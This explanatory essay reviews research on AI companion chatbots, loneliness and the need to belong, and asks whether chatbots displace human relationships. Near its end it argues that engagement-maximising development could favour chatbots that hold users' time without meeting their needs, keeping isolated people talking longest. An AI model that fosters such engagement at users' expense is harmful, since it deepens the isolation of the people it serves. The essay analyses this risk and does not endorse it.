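# AI Companions, Social Isolation and the Need to Belong: Do Chatbots Displace Human Relationships, and Does the Link Between Loneliness and Mortality Apply?

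## Loneliness, social isolation and the chatbots people talk to

Companion chatbots are programs that talk with people by text or speech and are offered as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce fluent replies. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT run on them too, and many people also use these assistants for company. Since the late 1970s, epidemiologists have found that people with few social ties die earlier, on average, than people with many, and later work found a similar pattern for loneliness. If chatbots leave people with less human company, does that carry a similar risk of early death?

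### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few social ties or little contact with people, whether or not one minds. A widower who lives alone on a farm, phones his daughter on Sundays and wants no more company than that is isolated but not lonely. A student who shares a flat with four others but thinks none of them would notice if she were unhappy is lonely without being isolated.

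Many people are both lonely and socially isolated, and either condition can lead to the other. But a chatbot can make one better and the other worse. Suppose the student starts talking to a chatbot in her room each evening and feels understood. Her loneliness falls, but if she used to spend those evenings in the shared kitchen, her contact with people falls too. A researcher who measured only her loneliness would record an improvement.

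Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires, usually the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which was developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, and comes in several lengths. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the eight-item version to 981 people. Respondents rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them, and their average rating is the score, from 1 to 4, with higher scores for lonelier people. None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who are reluctant to admit that they are.

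Large surveys often measure loneliness with a single question. For its survey *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children's online safety, asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 how often they feel lonely. A single question adds little to a survey's cost and is easy to understand, but it allows only a handful of answers, so small changes in loneliness don't show up.

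Isolation is objective, unlike loneliness, but researchers mostly rely on self-reports to measure it too. Epidemiologists often count social ties, such as being married, living with someone, seeing friends or relatives regularly, and belonging to a church or club. Researchers who study chatbots more often ask about contact. Fang and colleagues measured engagement with family and friends on a separate scale from 0 to 5. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked how much time people spent with others in person.

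These measures do not pick out the same people. A married man who seldom speaks to his wife scores well on a count of ties, and a shop assistant can spend eight hours a day around other people without having a friend. So if chatbot users spend fewer hours with other people, they do not necessarily have fewer of the ties that many mortality researchers counted.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

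Character.AI, whose users Zhang and colleagues studied, lets people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors, therapists and personas that other users have made. Replika offers one lasting companion, which its app store description calls a "romantic partner or mentor", as quoted in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps. The company reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

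The difference between these products and ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is how their makers present them, but people also use general-purpose assistants as companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who use text-based AI socially. When asked to name their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose assistant, 19.7% a dedicated companion app and 5.4% a chatbot inside a social platform, such as Grok or Meta AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also found general-purpose systems ahead, by 68% to 5%.

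Looking only at companion apps therefore misses most of the people who use AI for company. Still, the apps' share of the hours may be larger than their share of the users. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third (33%) had used it that way in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI in general were more likely to use it this way.

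US estimates of chatbot use range from very low to fairly high, and most of the variation seems to come from how the survey questions are worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. In the same survey, 10% had used them for emotional support or advice and only 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

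Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) put the share of adult internet users who have social or emotional interactions with AI at 27%. A third of those users consider the chatbot a friend. The report describes a broad set of uses, including asking for advice on important life issues and rehearsing difficult encounters, and many people who do these things would not call them companionship.

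The choice of sample also matters. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 UK adults had tried an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI. Of those, nearly a third had done so only once or twice, but 44% used one at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample. That share is probably too high for the country as a whole. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 92.7% of them had used a large language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that the paper cites. The paper's comparison between uses is more informative. Among people who use chatbots every week, 31% at least occasionally seek personal or emotional support and 14% engage in role-play or companionship, while 91% do practical tasks.

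The best-known figure for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. But only about one in three had used companions for social interaction or relationships. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reports that in autumn 2025, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only 16% had had casual conversations with them and 12% had sought emotional support or advice. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than one in ten of some 5,500 students talked to AI for companionship, though all of them attended schools enrolled in the foundation's mental health programmes.

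The use of chatbots for emotional support is growing. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of these, 63% had told nobody about it. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

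Few children would turn to a chatbot first to talk about feelings or personal problems. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

Companionship looks much less common in company records. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A broader category, "expressing", which includes reflection, exploration and play, makes up 11% in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude as emotional support, advice or companionship.

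These figures don't contradict the surveys, because they measure the share of messages rather than of people. If someone sends forty work questions a week and one message about a break-up, only about 2.4% of her messages are personal, but she could truthfully tell a pollster that she uses ChatGPT for support. The 1.9% share also still amounts to nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

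### How researchers study the effects

A single survey can show that two things go together but not which causes the other. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. AI use may have made some of them lonely, or lonely children may turn to AI, which would be reverse causation. The psychologist Anne Maheux suggested in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that both could be happening.

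A panel study follows the same people over time, so researchers can see which change came first. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. This is better than a single survey, but an outside event, such as losing a job, can still drive someone both towards a chatbot and away from friends. Also, nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second time, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

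Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial, assigning people by chance to versions of a chatbot that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how strongly they invited a bond. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in respects that nobody measured, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from the treatment. But a trial supports only the comparison built into it. All 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, so it can compare different ways of using a chatbot but not using one with using none.

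Studies often report results in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person lies from the average. At the start of that trial, loneliness averaged 2.22 on the scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of people would score between 1.45 and 2.99. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be less than 0.08 of a point, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves.

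The 467 social users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with their AI companions, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours. Since nobody can spend less than zero hours, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a minority of very heavy users pulls the average up.

### What would have to be true

For chatbots to endanger life in the way the mortality studies suggest, three things must hold:

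1. Chatbots reduce their users' contact with other people.
2. The loss of contact is large, and it lasts.
3. A loss of that kind shortens lives.

The argument depends on all three claims being true. If each had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Loneliness would still be a harm worth preventing even if the argument about mortality failed.

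Chatbot use could plausibly reduce human contact (displacement) because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, time and attention spent on a chatbot are not available for people. But chatbots could also bring people together. In Common Sense Media's census, 40% of the children who use AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. Public opinion does little to settle the question. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. When Pew asked Americans about their own relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt.

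How much contact people lose depends on what the chatbot replaces. Average use of 5.5 hours a week is about 47 minutes a day. Users lose no company if they would otherwise have spent that time watching television, but the loss is serious if they would have spent it at dinner with friends. It is more serious if it continues for years, which researchers cannot observe in month-long trials.

Fang and colleagues cite a risk of death nearly 30% higher among the chronically lonely. Most of the people counted in such figures became lonely or isolated before chatbots of this kind existed, through bereavement, illness, poverty or temperament. Some of those causes shorten life by themselves, so the same increase in risk may not apply to a person who sees less of her friends because she prefers talking to a chatbot.

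## The theory: what the need to belong requires, and when it is satisfied

Whether a chatbot can stand in for a friend depends on what people need from their friends. The psychologists Baumeister and Leary (1995) gave what has become the standard answer in *The Need to Belong*. After reviewing a large body of earlier research, they argued that people have a strong and probably innate drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships. Their article had about 22,000 citations by 2020, according to *Reflections on the 25th anniversary of Baumeister & Leary's seminal paper* (Gabriel, 2020).

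Baumeister and Leary call belonging a need rather than a want because, they argue, going without it damages people's health or their ability to cope with life, instead of causing only temporary distress. People without close ties have more mental and physical illness, but much of the evidence is correlational, as Baumeister and Leary acknowledge. Illness may lead to isolation, for instance, if other people avoid those who are already ill.

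Freud had earlier traced people's need for company to the sex drive and to the bond between child and parent, and John Bowlby, the founder of attachment theory, at first traced it to the infant's tie to its mother. In Baumeister and Leary's version, any other human being can in principle help to satisfy the need, which does not come from any one relationship. They suggest that it evolved because groups could share food, hunt large animals and keep watch for predators, so a child who hated being left alone was more likely to survive. They regard this explanation as plausible but unproven.

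### Frequent contact and a lasting bond

To belong, people need frequent contact with the same few others and a stable bond with them. The contact should ideally be pleasant, but Baumeister and Leary thought it more important that most of it be free of conflict. The bond is a matter of belief: "the person must believe that the other cares about his or her welfare", and must expect the relationship to last.

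Because belief matters, ten minutes of small talk with a sister helps to satisfy the need, while the same conversation with a stranger at a bus stop hardly does. On this view, strangers appeal to us mainly as possible friends, and time with people we dislike does not help to satisfy the need. The relationships need not be intimate, though. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man with no family or close friends who is content because he belongs to a radical political movement.

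If people need both bonds and contact, those with only one should be worse off than those with both, but slightly better off than those with neither. The evidence on people who have bonds without contact mostly fits this prediction. Married couples who lived apart for work valued their marriages but missed the small talk. They found the telephone adequate for practical matters but much less good for enjoying each other's company. Wives of submariners suffered anxiety, depression and physical illness during their husbands' long absences, and mothers in prison used every means they had to stay in touch with their children. Baumeister and Leary judged this evidence broad and consistent but methodologically weak, because few studies included a well-chosen comparison group.

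Contact without a bond is the more important case for chatbots, which are available at any hour but may not care about anyone. There is even less evidence on this case. Baumeister and Leary's main example was prostitutes, who have frequent and physically intimate contact with clients. In several observational studies, prostitutes still tried to build lasting ties with regular clients or other men. Baumeister and Leary acknowledged finding no rigorous evidence that this kind of contact satisfies the need even partly.

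Research on loneliness gives somewhat better support. Lonely people spend about as much time with others as everyone else does, but less of it with friends and family. There is also fairly good evidence that hostile contact doesn't satisfy the need. Happily married people were healthier than people in unsupportive relationships, and a bad marriage may be worse for health and happiness than living alone.

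Baumeister and Leary say their theory would be refuted if many people lived happy, healthy lives in social isolation, or if many people had no reaction when they were about to gain or lose an important relationship. One person who is content alone would not refute it, because Baumeister and Leary allow for differences in how strongly people feel the need to belong.

Some replies to apparent counterexamples make the theory harder to test. Shy people often avoid company, which looks like evidence against a universal need for it. The reply is that shy people want relationships badly and keep quiet to avoid rejection. That may well be true, but if both seeking and avoiding company can be signs of the need, researchers need a way to measure it other than watching what people do.

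### Satiation and substitution

Baumeister and Leary expected the need to belong to work in a similar way to hunger. A hungry person loses interest in food after a large meal, and will usually accept rice if there is no bread. Likewise, people should be less motivated to seek company once their need to belong is met (satiation), and one bond should be able to replace another that meets the same need (substitution). Both predictions follow from the idea that people need a certain amount of belonging and gain little from more. Two new close relationships may transform the life of someone who had none, but may make hardly any difference to someone who already had six.

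Students seem to behave as satiation predicts. A university is full of possible friends, but in one study the average student had the great majority of their meaningful interactions with the same six people. Students in another study rated "having lots of friends" near the bottom of their social goals. Similarly, as couples grow closer, they spend less time with others, including old friends.

Baumeister and Leary's most direct evidence came from experiments with children, which Gewirtz and Baer began in 1958. Praise usually makes children do better at a task. It had a stronger effect on children who had just spent a short time alone, but no effect on children whom an adult had just interviewed, praising and admiring whatever they said about themselves. Later experiments gave the same result and showed that it was specific to approval, since the children responded to other rewards as before.

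These experiments show that a burst of admiration can briefly reduce a child's desire for more of it, even when it comes from someone the child has no bond with. They cannot show that the need to belong can be satiated, because they lasted minutes and involved no lasting relationship.

Much of the evidence for substitution comes from people who had lost a relationship or never had it. Childless elderly widows who had more and better contact with other people were happier. Among elderly women with children, happiness did not depend on how much they saw of anyone else, perhaps because visits from their children already gave them the minimum contact they needed. Divorced people have high rates of illness, suicide and accidental death, and remarriage reduces or removes the excess. Inmates in women's prisons often form substitute families, in which they act as one another's parents, husbands,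 wives, children and grandparents.

But some relationships cannot replace others. Women who had joined substitute families in prison still worked hard to keep their bonds with their real children, and good friendships did not make up for the harm of a bad marriage. Substitution seems to work best between relationships of the same type, as when a widow remarries. It also takes time, because intimacy and shared experience develop slowly.

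Baumeister and Leary called this evidence "neither systematic enough nor unambiguous enough" to establish either satiation or substitution. The figures on remarriage, for example, would look much the same if healthier divorcees were more likely to remarry.

The authors' rival explanation for why couples withdraw from their friends is that people have limited time. Suppose a new couple stop seeing their friends on Fridays. If the relationship has satisfied their need for company, they will not miss their friends much and probably won't ring them even when a Friday is free. If they have only run out of evenings, they will miss their friends and ring them as soon as they have a free one. A researcher who only counted hours could not tell which explanation was right. The same difficulty arises whenever someone spends less time with people after taking up something new, such as a partner, a job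 or a chatbot.

### Experiments on acceptance and rejection

In *Satiated With Belongingness*, DeWall, Baumeister and Vohs (2008) reported seven experiments that they described as the first direct tests of satiation. In the first, 36 students took a personality test and received partly invented results. Some read that they could expect good, lasting relationships throughout life, and others that they would probably end up alone. All the students then played Operation, a game in which the player uses tweezers to lift small objects out of holes without touching the sides. The experimenter told half of them that the game measured traits that help in relationships, such as empathy.

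Average number of errors:

| Predicted future | No explanation of the game | "It measures social skills" |
|---|---|---|
| Good relationships | 9.25 | 15.00 |
| Alone | 14.44 | 7.82 |

The students who expected a life full of friends played worse when they thought the game tested their social skills, while those who expected to be alone played much better. DeWall and colleagues explain this by satiation. They argue that the students who expected friends no longer cared about proving that others would like them, while those who expected to be alone cared more than usual.

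The later experiments gave similar results with other tasks. When students held an arm in near-freezing water, those given the friendly forecast lasted 34 seconds on average if they thought that endurance showed social skill, and 63 seconds if they had not been told this. Offering money removed the difference. Accepted students solved 7.7 word puzzles when they thought the puzzles tested social skills, but 14.3 when they could also earn up to $20, so they were able to do well but had not been trying. In an experiment on rejection, telling rejected students that a task predicted good health and eyesight did not help them the way telling them it predicted good relationships did.

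This is better evidence than anything in the 1995 review, but it does not show that company reduces the desire for company. The accepted students had not spent time with anyone; they had only read a prediction. They may have stopped trying simply because they had just learned whether people would like them. DeWall and colleagues themselves say that they changed people's beliefs about their own traits. They also did not measure whether accepted students then sought less contact with others, which is the effect that matters for displacement.

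The results might not hold up in larger studies. With 36 students divided among four conditions, each group had only about nine, so a few unusual people could produce a large difference. In the last and biggest experiment, with 153 students, the expected pattern appeared in the proportion of arithmetic problems that students got right, but was not statistically significant in the number they got right. DeWall and colleagues report both results and explain why they prefer the proportion, but specifying that measure in a plan published in advance would have been more convincing. In a joint study published in 2016, 23 laboratories tested a well-known claim from Baumeister's other work, that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, and found an effect close to zero. That study didn't test satiation, but it is a reason for caution about small experiments on self-control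 from the same period.

If people seek less company when their need to belong is satisfied, they should seek more when it is frustrated. Maner and colleagues tested this in 2007, in experiments that DeWall and colleagues summarise. Rejected people judged neutral faces to be more sociable, preferred working with others to working alone, and were generous to someone they expected to meet. But when generosity could not win them acceptance, they behaved selfishly. In other experiments, rejected people became more aggressive and less cooperative, which makes it harder to form friendships.

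DeWall and colleagues reconcile these findings by supposing that rejected people make an effort to connect only when they see a real chance of acceptance. If they are right, isolated people will go back to others only if they expect a welcome. Those who don't might stay at home, however strong their need to belong.

### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues proposed that loneliness may be a painful signal that prompts us to repair our relationships, much as hunger prompts us to eat. On this account, anything that relieved the feeling without supplying the missing relationships would also remove a reason to look for them.

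*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova et al., 2020) tested the comparison with hunger on 40 adults who had plenty of friends and did not live alone. Each spent ten hours in a room without people, phones, email or fiction, though they had puzzles and non-social games. On another day they went without food for ten hours. After the isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than at the start. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100 after the isolation, and their craving for food averaged 80 after the fast.

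The participants then lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers. The researchers focused on a small region of the midbrain that is active when people crave food or addictive drugs. In the parts of the midbrain most sensitive to reward and novelty, food pictures produced a stronger response after fasting than after isolation, and the reverse was true for social pictures. When the researchers instead defined the region by its anatomy, the difference for social pictures was not statistically significant.

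The comparison with an ordinary day gives the hunger analogy less support. Participants reported craving company more after isolation than on an ordinary day, but their midbrain response to social pictures was not significantly higher. Their response to food fell instead. Tomova and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that going without something narrows our attention to it rather than strengthening our response to it. The experiment is good evidence that a day alone makes sociable people want company, but weaker evidence that the brain processes this want as it does hunger.

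A second laboratory study found the same change in people's feelings and compared its size with that of hunger. Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, had 30 young women spend three eight-hour days in a laboratory room, one with meals but no social contact, one with contact but no meals, and one with both. The contact was four half-hour calls with friends or family. Isolation raised loneliness by 13 points out of 100, while going without food raised hunger by 33. Both left the women about equally tired and short of energy. In a follow-up with 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown, days without company had the same effect on energy, but only in people who lived alone or were especially sociable.

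Half-hour video calls with a friend every two hours seem to have slowed the growth of the women's desire for contact without stopping it. Their desire rose by about 3.7 points an hour when they were isolated, and by about 1.5 points an hour on the day when they could eat and make calls. Hunger did not rise on that day. Telephone calls similarly only partly helped the couples who lived apart.

Many animals seem to regulate their social contact too. Researchers call this social homeostasis, by analogy with the way the body regulates food intake. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, a short period alone led mice to spend more time with other mice. The extra contact came mostly early in the test and then tailed off. The researchers think this may be satiation, but it may also have happened because the other mouse was no longer new.

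Long isolation has different effects from short isolation. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that in laboratory animals, isolation lasting anywhere from one hour to one week has much the same effects on behaviour. The effects of chronic isolation appear after about two weeks and get worse with time. Nobody knows how these periods translate to humans. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* notes that isolation ought to drive people towards others as hunger drives them to food, but that lasting loneliness tends to go with less activity in brain regions involved in motivation.

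Tomova and colleagues found a hint of this even among their well-connected volunteers. Those who had been somewhat lonelier before the experiment craved company less when they saw the social pictures after ten hours alone. Long-term loneliness may have dulled their desire for company. But they also tended to respond less to pictures of food, so perhaps people whose brains respond weakly to rewards in general are more likely to become lonely. If loneliness does dull the desire for company, it weakens the signal to seek company in the people who need it most.

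### Must the caring be mutual?

Unlike hunger, which you can't satisfy by believing that you have eaten, the need to belong is satisfied partly by believing that someone cares about you. Does it matter whether that belief is true, or whether you care about them in return?

Baumeister and Leary are not consistent about whether the need to belong requires mutual concern. When they first define the need, they describe a bond in which two people are concerned for each other's welfare. A few pages later they say that mutual concern would be ideal but may be "merely desirable rather than essential", and that the deciding factor may be whether a person feels that someone else has a lasting concern for them.

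Most of the evidence they then cite suggests that one-sided relationships disappoint. In one study of friendship, satisfaction rose with the sum of what people received and what they gave, contrary to the economist's expectation it tested, that people would be most satisfied when they received a lot and gave little. People therefore preferred relationships in which they also looked after the other person. Among dating couples, unequal involvement strongly predicted a break-up, and the more involved partner was often the one who left. In Baumeister's research on unrequited love, people who loved without return described the experience as unpleasant, and so, to the researchers' surprise, did people who received love they could not return.

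Baumeister and Leary also point out that a woman who lives with only a husband tends to be happier than a woman who lives with only a child, who cannot look after her in return. This is weak evidence, because single mothers also tend to have less money, sleep and help. Overall, they called the evidence on mutuality scattered and fragmentary but consistent, and did not decide whether mutual care is a need or only a preference.

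This uncertainty leaves open whether a chatbot could meet the need. If feeling cared for is enough, someone might satisfy the need by talking often to a chatbot that she believes cares about her and will continue to. Under the theory, this belief does not have to be true, but she does have to hold it, and many people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may not. Even the users who told Elon University that they consider a chatbot a friend may not think that it cares about them.

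If mutual care is essential, a chatbot that feels nothing cannot provide it. But the studies of one-sided relationships don't show that users would notice its absence. A rejected lover knows that the other person does not love him, and this knowledge may be what hurts. Those studies included nobody who wrongly believed that their affection was returned, as a chatbot user might.

If people are more satisfied when they also give, as the finding about friendship suggests, a chatbot that listens patiently and needs nothing might be less satisfying than a friend who sometimes needs a lift to the hospital. But a chatbot can be made to express needs, and the user might then feel that she is looking after it.

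Tomova and colleagues consider it a vital open question how much social interaction people need, and what kind. Gabriel writes that since 1995 many researchers have widened the theory from a need for close relationships to a need for all kinds of social connection. Her examples include compliments, conversations with strangers, and social surrogates, such as television characters, which give a feeling of company without another person being present. In the original theory, a pleasant talk with a stranger was mainly a first step towards a friendship.

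Chatbots are more likely to satisfy the need to belong under the wider version, but that version is also harder to refute. Baumeister and Leary accepted that their hypothesis would fail if many people were happy and healthy in isolation. If television characters and passing strangers can also satisfy the need, a defender of the theory could argue that such people meet it by watching television or greeting strangers.

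## What the theory predicts for chatbots built to hold attention

Baumeister and Leary did not discuss chatbots in their 1995 paper, so any prediction about chatbots is an inference from their theory. What satiation and substitution mean for a chatbot user depends on what the chatbot does for her.

### Four things a chatbot might do

A chatbot might fully meet a user's need to belong if all she requires is to believe that it cares about her. Seeing less of other people would then do her no harm. One Replika user interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) stopped looking for human dates after meeting a chatbot that could provide "all I need".

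A chatbot might ease the feeling of loneliness without providing a bond. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* describes a model in which the brain compares a person's social contact with a set point and prompts the person to act when contact falls below it. The person may then seek company or turn to "other sources of relief".

In mice, soft touch can reduce the drive for company even when no other mouse is present. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated female mice from their cagemates and measured how much contact they sought when reunited. Mice kept for three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell the others, sought about as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with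 soft cloth, but not after running through a bare tunnel. Running through the cloth tunnel also inhibited more than 90% of the brain cells that the researchers had linked to isolation. Chatbots offer words rather than touch, so this shows only that it is possible for a substitute to reduce the drive for company.

The Replika user's remark fits either possibility, because a person who no longer feels lonely would be satisfied whether or not she had a real bond. Baumeister and Leary's distinction between needs and wants suggests a way to tell which is true. If the chatbot only relieves her loneliness without meeting the need to belong, her health or ability to cope should eventually suffer, even though she does not feel lonely.

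A chatbot might also do neither and simply take up time, as a video game does. Its users should go on missing people.

Finally, a chatbot might give people practice or confidence that leads to more human contact. Baumeister and Leary suggested that people may value talking to strangers partly as a chance to practise social skills and find out whether they can attract others, and a chatbot might serve a similar purpose. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) proposes that people who want to connect with others are more inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike, which may help habits from those conversations carry over to interactions with people. Researchers had a similar debate about social networking sites, between what *The associations of use of social network sites with perceived social support* calls the "stimulation" and "displacement" hypotheses.

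### A worked example

Suppose a woman needs 10 units of belonging a day. She gets 4 units from each hour with people, so she seeks 2.5 hours of company. She has 3.5 free hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching television.

The units are invented, but the idea dates back to at least 1996, when O'Connor and Rosenblood proposed that conversations provide "social calories" and that the number depends on the other person and on the type and length of the conversation.

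The woman starts talking to a chatbot for two hours a day, and each hour feels worth 2 units. She feels she already has 4 of her 10 units, so she seeks only 1.5 hours with people, which provide the other 6. If the chat gives no lasting benefit, her real belonging has fallen from 10 units to 6.

More generally, if an hour of chat feels worth *f* units of belonging but provides *b*, then *c* hours of chat reduce her belonging by (*f* − *b*) × *c*. In this example, the loss is (2 − 0) × 2 = 4 units. Satiation therefore does harm only to the extent that *f* exceeds *b*. If the two are equal, she sees less of people but loses no belonging.

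| What two hours of chat do | Hours with people | Belonging she feels | Belonging she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Meet the need | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Only quiet the feeling | 1.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Only take time | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

Her hours with people fall by the same amount in all three chatbot rows. If the chat only takes up time, she feels short of company, which gives her a reason to chat less. If it also eases that feeling, she loses that reason, and her time with people could stay reduced for years.

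Practicing conversation with a chatbot would not help this woman, who already had all the company she wanted. If it made her conversations with people rewarding enough to give her 5 units an hour, she would need only two hours of company. But practice could help a shy man who also needs 10 units and can manage only one hour of company a day, which gives him 4. If it gives him the confidence for a second hour, his belonging rises to 8.

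The example assumes that people have a daily quota of contact, and that contact early in the day reduces how much they seek later. In *The Regulation of Social Interaction in Everyday Life*, Hall tested similar ideas by texting 116 American students and adults five times a day for five days. Each text asked whether they had just had a social interaction and how much they would like to be completely alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. The odds that someone was in company at the next text, typically more than two hours later, were about 10% lower for each point by which their wish to be alone exceeded their own average. Their wish to be alone the day before made no difference, as one would expect if people regulate contact day by day.

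Hall found less support for the assumption about satiation. People who had just been in company were not reliably less likely to be in company when next texted, and he could not reproduce O'Connor and Rosenblood's evidence for satiation. He points out that satiation may depend on how much contact a person has had over the whole day, which his questions did not measure. Even so, the step that the example most depends on has little support from evidence about everyday life.

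### Three routes to less human contact

The woman in the example saw people less because the chatbot felt like company. Even when a chatbot doesn't feel like company, using it can reduce human contact by taking up time and by making people less likely to ask each other for help.

The best evidence on what people give up to spend time online comes from social media. In a randomised experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Facebook had been displacing both, so time spent with a chatbot probably displaces a similar mixture, though the proportions may differ.

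People also meet or ring each other because they need something. A man whose car won't start might once have rung his brother, and they would have talked about other things too. If he asks ChatGPT instead, the call never happens, even if he thinks of ChatGPT as just a manual. This could affect anyone who uses a general-purpose assistant, including the many people who tell pollsters they never use AI for company.

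Some evidence suggests that people use chatbots to avoid asking others for support. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users often turned to AI companions when other help was unavailable or hard to ask for, and not all of them were socially isolated. Some ChatGPT users in *Digital Companionship* confided in it about difficulties at work that might have strained a human relationship. Sparing a friend repeated conversations about a bad manager may even protect the friendship. But if people are more satisfied with friendships in which they give as well as receive, a friend whom nobody asks for help also misses some of that satisfaction.

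Interviews with young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) suggest that a companion that is always available and asks for nothing may also make the compromises of a human relationship seem less worthwhile. This does not follow from the idea of satiation, which implies that a woman whose need is satisfied should enjoy her boyfriend's company as much as before when they are together. If she compares him with a chatbot, she may enjoy it less. Either explanation could account for one participant's report that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

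*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) warns of a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots, see less of other people and so become lonelier. Satiation alone would not produce this loop, because the woman in the example isn't lonely once she feels that she has all 10 units. The loop can occur only if the relief is incomplete or wears off, or if the chatbot takes up time without giving relief.

### Why rewarding minutes can favour an unsatisfying chatbot

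Developers reward an engagement-maximising chatbot for keeping people talking. But if the need to belong works like hunger, people will stop talking sooner to a chatbot that satisfies them quickly. Suppose someone is 4 units short of the belonging she needs. If the chatbot provides 2 units an hour, she stops after two hours. At 1 unit an hour, she needs four hours. At half a unit an hour, she would need eight, and she would probably give up first.

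So the less relief a chatbot gives, the more time users spend with it, unless it gives so little that they give up. A developer who keeps whichever version people use longest could end up with a chatbot that is appealing but slow to satisfy, even if no one intended that.

This argument assumes that users want a fixed amount of relief and have no better way of getting it. A woman who gets 4 units of relief an hour from her friends should go back to them if the chatbot gets worse, but the shy man may not feel able to do the same. If the argument is right, an unsatisfying chatbot would keep isolated people using it longest.

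A chatbot that relieves slowly would also displace more human contact because it takes up more time. The woman with 3.5 free hours could get 4 units from the better chatbot and still have 1.5 hours for people. Getting the same 4 units from the worse one would take more time than she has.

Because people act on impulse, engagement can also rise without any benefit to users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares social media users to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps without meaning to. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, even though the guest may want to stop eating them.

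In their mathematical model, a user decides by considered judgement whether to visit a platform and when she has had enough. But after each post there is some chance that she reads the next one on impulse, whether or not she has had enough. Suppose she wants to read five posts on average, and each is worth 2 to her and takes time worth 1 to read.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Posts read, on average | Net benefit of a visit |
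|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

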